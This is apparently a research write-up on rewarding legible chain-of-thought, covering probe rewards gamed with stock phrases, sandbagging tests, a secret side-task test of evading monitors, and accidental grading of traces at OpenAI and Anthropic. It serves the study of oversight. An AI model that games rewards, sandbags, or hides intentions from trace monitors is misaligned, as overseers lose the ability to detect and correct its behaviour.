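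The probe had learned to recognize a style of writing. In the solutions used to train it, correct answers tended to include phrases like "step by step", "therefore" and "verified". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase. After ordinary outcome-based training, 15% of outputs contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second probe-reward run, every output contained at least three, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. In one probe-reward run the model learned to write many answers per puzzle, and in the other it learned to commit early to a single answer, so a developer trying to block the exploit in advance would have had to guess which one would appear.

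Two milder uses of the probe avoided the collapse. Multiplying its rating by the checker's score capped the reward for any wrong answer at 0.1, and accuracy held steady. In the other, the probe selected which four of eight solutions the model would learn from, while the checker alone set the reward. Accuracy again held steady, but the average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Selection by the probe still changed how the model wrote, so a developer who uses a readability score to filter training examples is also training on it.

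The experiment used one tiny model on one kind of puzzle, and the score measured correctness rather than readability. The students ran the reward experiment only at this size, though the probe worked nearly as well on a model three times larger. The parallel with readability is still close, because the probe was supposed to measure substance and ended up rewarding phrases that usually accompany it. Few readability metrics come close to the probe's 98% accuracy, even before they are used as rewards.

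### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said and done

Both companies want to keep traces largely out of the reward, mainly to help with monitoring. Korbak and colleagues explain that an unscored trace is valuable because it can contain information that the model learns not to show in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought," which does not rule out weaker pressure, and to keep testing whether its models' traces can be monitored. They promise to publish the results with each new frontier reasoning model for as long as monitoring remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

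The tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They measure whether a second model, the monitor, can work out something about the first model's behaviour from its trace. Some change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In a third group, the monitor has to identify properties of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, the scores rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might still make traces harder to monitor.

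These scores can mislead even when nobody trains on them. In one such run, a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to show monitorability falling late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring a monitor on cases with nothing to detect. They now use some of each problem's samples to decide whether the problem shows a real effect, and the rest to measure the monitor. The apparent drop disappeared, because after about step 600 too few problems qualified for a score.

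Anthropic states a stricter rule, that it does not train against any monitor that reads traces or activations, but its risk report lists two exceptions. Filters with access to traces had screened some of the example transcripts from earlier models. And because of a technical error, the code that computes rewards had access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

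In some of these episodes, the reward came partly from preference models, which learn to predict which output people would prefer. Preference models that are shown the trace will probably score better-looking traces higher, so Anthropic may have unintentionally trained on a readability reward. Anthropic does not know whether this changed the model's reasoning significantly. It reports that Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning text, so the original wording wasn't conveying hidden information that it needed there. But in a test where the model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate on long traces was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic doesn't attribute the rise to the error but can't rule it out.

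Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the error that affected 8% of episodes as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been visible, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid that. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that the 8% error was easy to catch. It estimates that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed it. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. At 0.01%, though, the same check would miss the problem 99% of the time. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes too.

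Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's process. It acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable traces, and it credits the company for disclosing the error. It also suspects that these incidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their traces than OpenAI's do. Claude sometimes reasons in its visible output, where training does apply pressure, and the effect may carry over to the trace.

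The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Some models that graded outputs during training could see the traces, and for GPT-5.4 Thinking the affected grader scored 1.5% of outputs. OpenAI found the problem with a new system that scans training runs for exposed traces. It argued that the mistake did little harm, because seeing the traces had no measurable effect on the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

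Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining worry applies to any held-out diagnostic. If one affected trace in a thousand mentioned a troubling goal and the grader marked down only those traces, the policy could learn to omit such mentions while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI's check of the grader also could not rule out an effect on 1% of its scores. Redwood guesses that the training run might have produced ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of 1.5% of those tokens would still be 1.5 billion. A steady diagnostic is good evidence only about the properties it measures, and rare admissions may disappear much sooner than the average trace changes.

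### Whether a reward can shape wording alone

If developers keep every readability score out of training, they can detect a decline in readability but can't use the scores to prevent it. In DeepSeek's 7B ablation, language mixing grew without the language reward and stayed under control with it, with little loss of accuracy. If Sullivan and Koller are right that drift appears when a model learns something new, the most advanced models will drift most. A developer who never rewards or penalizes the trace could end up with one that reflects the model's reasoning accurately but that nobody can read.

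Guan and colleagues give the best argument for a middle course. They say a trace can fail a monitor because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor can't understand it. Penalising a trace's content can make it less informative, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found. A reward for plain wording addresses only the second failure and doesn't penalise any particular statement. The model could still write that it plans to copy the answer, as long as it used clear English. OpenAI's stated aim would allow such a reward, since it rules out only strong pressure.

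Two pairs of sentences can test whether a given score respects this distinction. In the first pair, the wording is equally plain but the content differs:

- "I remember this answer from a textbook, so I will give 42."
- "This answer follows from the last equation, so I will give 42."

The sentences in the second pair have the same content, but one is in plain English and the other mixes English, Chinese and private abbreviations. A score that measured only wording would rate the sentences in the first pair equally and those in the second pair differently.

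A language detector nearly passes. Both sentences in the first pair are in English, so they get the same reward, and text that mixes languages usually gets less. Perplexity is more doubtful. An admission of recall is probably rarer in a reference model's training text than a routine remark about equations, so it would have higher perplexity. In a 500-token trace, a 15-token sentence that averages 3 nats instead of 1 raises the overall average by only 0.06. But on questions that the policy always gets right, even a difference this small can decide which trace gets reinforced.

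Scores that depend on the text's meaning do worse on the first pair. A judge asked whether each step follows from earlier ones should prefer the second sentence, because a remembered answer doesn't. A derivation would also help a weaker reader more, whether or not the model had used it. Kim and Lee's translator has the same incentive to replace a recalled answer with a clean argument.

The distinction between wording and content holds best for the crudest scores, which are also the easiest to satisfy with unreadable text. The language detector in M-Thinker's reward identified a jumble of Thai, Korean, Chinese and English as Thai because it did not take meaning into account. To detect that a step lacks an explanation, a scorer has to identify what the step was, which requires judging content.

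Even a score that ignores content can affect content indirectly. Li and colleagues saw QwQ-32B-Preview switch languages completely when it was stuck. A penalty for switching would fall mostly on traces like those, including any sentences where the model says it is stuck. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because none of the teams that trained with language rewards measured whether a monitor could still learn as much from the traces. A team could test this fairly simply by repeating DeepSeek's ablation and running OpenAI's published evaluations on both models. If the two models scored alike on hints, cheating and solution methods, a light reward for language would look much safer than it does now.

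### A weaker reader as the diagnostic

OpenAI's evaluations measure whether a trace reveals particular facts. A readability diagnostic also has to show whether a less capable reader can follow the argument. Transfer utility, Roytburg and colleagues' measure of how much a trace helps small models, is a good candidate. They studied 84,396 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles, using only problems that all the large models had solved. They cut each trace at up to 50 depths, from 2% to 100%.

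The obvious way to game the measure is to state the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether this explained their rankings by dropping every portion that already contained the correct answer. The new ranking of the 12 models correlated with the original at 0.84 on average. Length mattered more. Longer traces scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), but a ranking adjusted for length still correlated with the original at 0.73. The choice of small model made little difference, since the two they used gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 and a third model with 7 billion parameters largely agreed.

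They also propose a second score to catch traces that give everything away at once. For each trace, they record the depth at which the small model first gets the right answer, then compute how evenly these depths are spread:

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of depths)

h(x) is the share of traces in which the first right answer comes at depth x. The score is 0 if every trace gives the answer in its first 2%, and 1 if the first right answers fall evenly across all 50 depths. This detects a policy that always starts with the answer. But the score measures variation between traces, so a policy that gave the answer at a random point in each trace would also score close to 1. Anyone using it on a trained model would also need to keep the version without the answers.

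The best evidence that transfer utility measures something useful comes from a monitoring experiment. Roytburg and colleagues gave small models complete traces and asked them to judge whether each was correct. Some of the wrong traces had natural mistakes and came from problems that most of the large models had failed, while in others a larger model had inserted a mistake halfway and carried it through to the end. On mathematics, models whose traces had higher transfer utility were much easier to monitor. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, transfer utility correlated at about 0.9 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were really wrong. After adjusting for length, the correlation was 0.84 for inserted mistakes but only 0.48 for natural ones.

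The contrast between individual models is easier to interpret. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of wrong traces that the monitor catches. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Model that wrote the traces | Monitor's F1, inserted mistakes | Monitor's F1, natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The monitor had the most trouble with the natural mistakes of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models. Natural mistakes are the ones a real monitor would face. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because they made their natural mistakes on problems of different difficulty.

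Other subjects gave weaker results. On the logic puzzles, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms, but not with the monitor finding more mistakes. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after the adjustment for length, probably because the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. These correlations come from about a dozen models that differ in many ways, and Roytburg and colleagues say they haven't shown that raising transfer utility would make a model easier to monitor.

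They also scored the traces with two general reward models and a third that grades individual steps. On problems that all 12 models had solved, these scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility, between −0.09 and +0.02 for individual traces. The team presents this as a gap in current reward models, which do not reward traces for helping a weaker reader. The low correlation is an advantage when transfer utility is used as a diagnostic, because training a policy on one of these reward models would not directly reward raising it, so a change in transfer utility would be fairly independent evidence. That holds only if the correlation stays low during training, which nobody has tested.

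Roytburg and colleagues instead suggest adding legibility to the reward alongside correctness. Lee and colleagues did something similar by rewarding solutions that a smaller model can finish, which raised accuracy. A developer may well want that gain, but would then need another way to measure whether the traces became easier to follow. A different small reader model would be a weak replacement, because the small readers' scores agreed closely before any training.

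### Dividing scores between training and diagnosis

A score is safest to train on if it can't react to what a trace says, and if the developer holds out another measure that would reveal a fake improvement. The evidence so far suggests roughly this division:

| Score | Suggested use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines in the target language, checks for repetition | Training, gated on a correct answer | Nearly blind to content, and the ways to cheat it are fairly well known |
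| Whether a smaller model can finish the solution | Training only if another kind of test measures readability | Tests correctness, but rewards giving the answer away |
| Perplexity under a fixed model | Diagnosis, as a cheap warning | Stock phrases raise the score, and it reacts to content |
| Judge's grade for legibility | Diagnosis | Reacts to content and may accept padding |
| Transfer utility, with the answers removed | Diagnosis | Nearly unrelated to the reward models tested so far |
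| Paraphrase test | Diagnosis | Detects private codes, though not padding |
| Monitorability evaluations and misbehaviour monitors | Diagnosis only | Training on them would weaken the safeguard itself |
| People reading a random sample of traces | Diagnosis | Too slow for a reward, and the best check on all the others |

Gating alone does not keep the first kind of reward mild, so a developer would also have to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dobler and colleagues did. The developer should measure language mixing with something other than the detector used in the reward, as Wang and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.

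Monitorability and misbehaviour are the most important measurements to keep out of the reward. When training on a misbehaviour monitor goes wrong, the trace still looks fine, whereas a language reward that goes wrong produces a trace that a person can see is hard to read. Keeping out a smaller model's success is the most debatable choice, because the accuracy gain from rewarding it is real and nobody has yet shown a model gaming the reward.

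Developers will still want to act on a diagnostic that shows a problem, but each time they do, the diagnostic loses a little of its independence. Anthropic's procedure limits this loss with a split like the one between training, validation and test sets in machine learning. Its audits and monitors serve as the test set, and nobody adjusts training against them. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small separate evaluation that reproduces it, tries out fixes on that evaluation, and draws the training data for the fix from a third source. For readability, a developer who saw transfer utility fall would look for the cause, such as a reward for short traces. The developer would test a fix on other problems with other readers, and measure transfer utility again only when the new model was finished.
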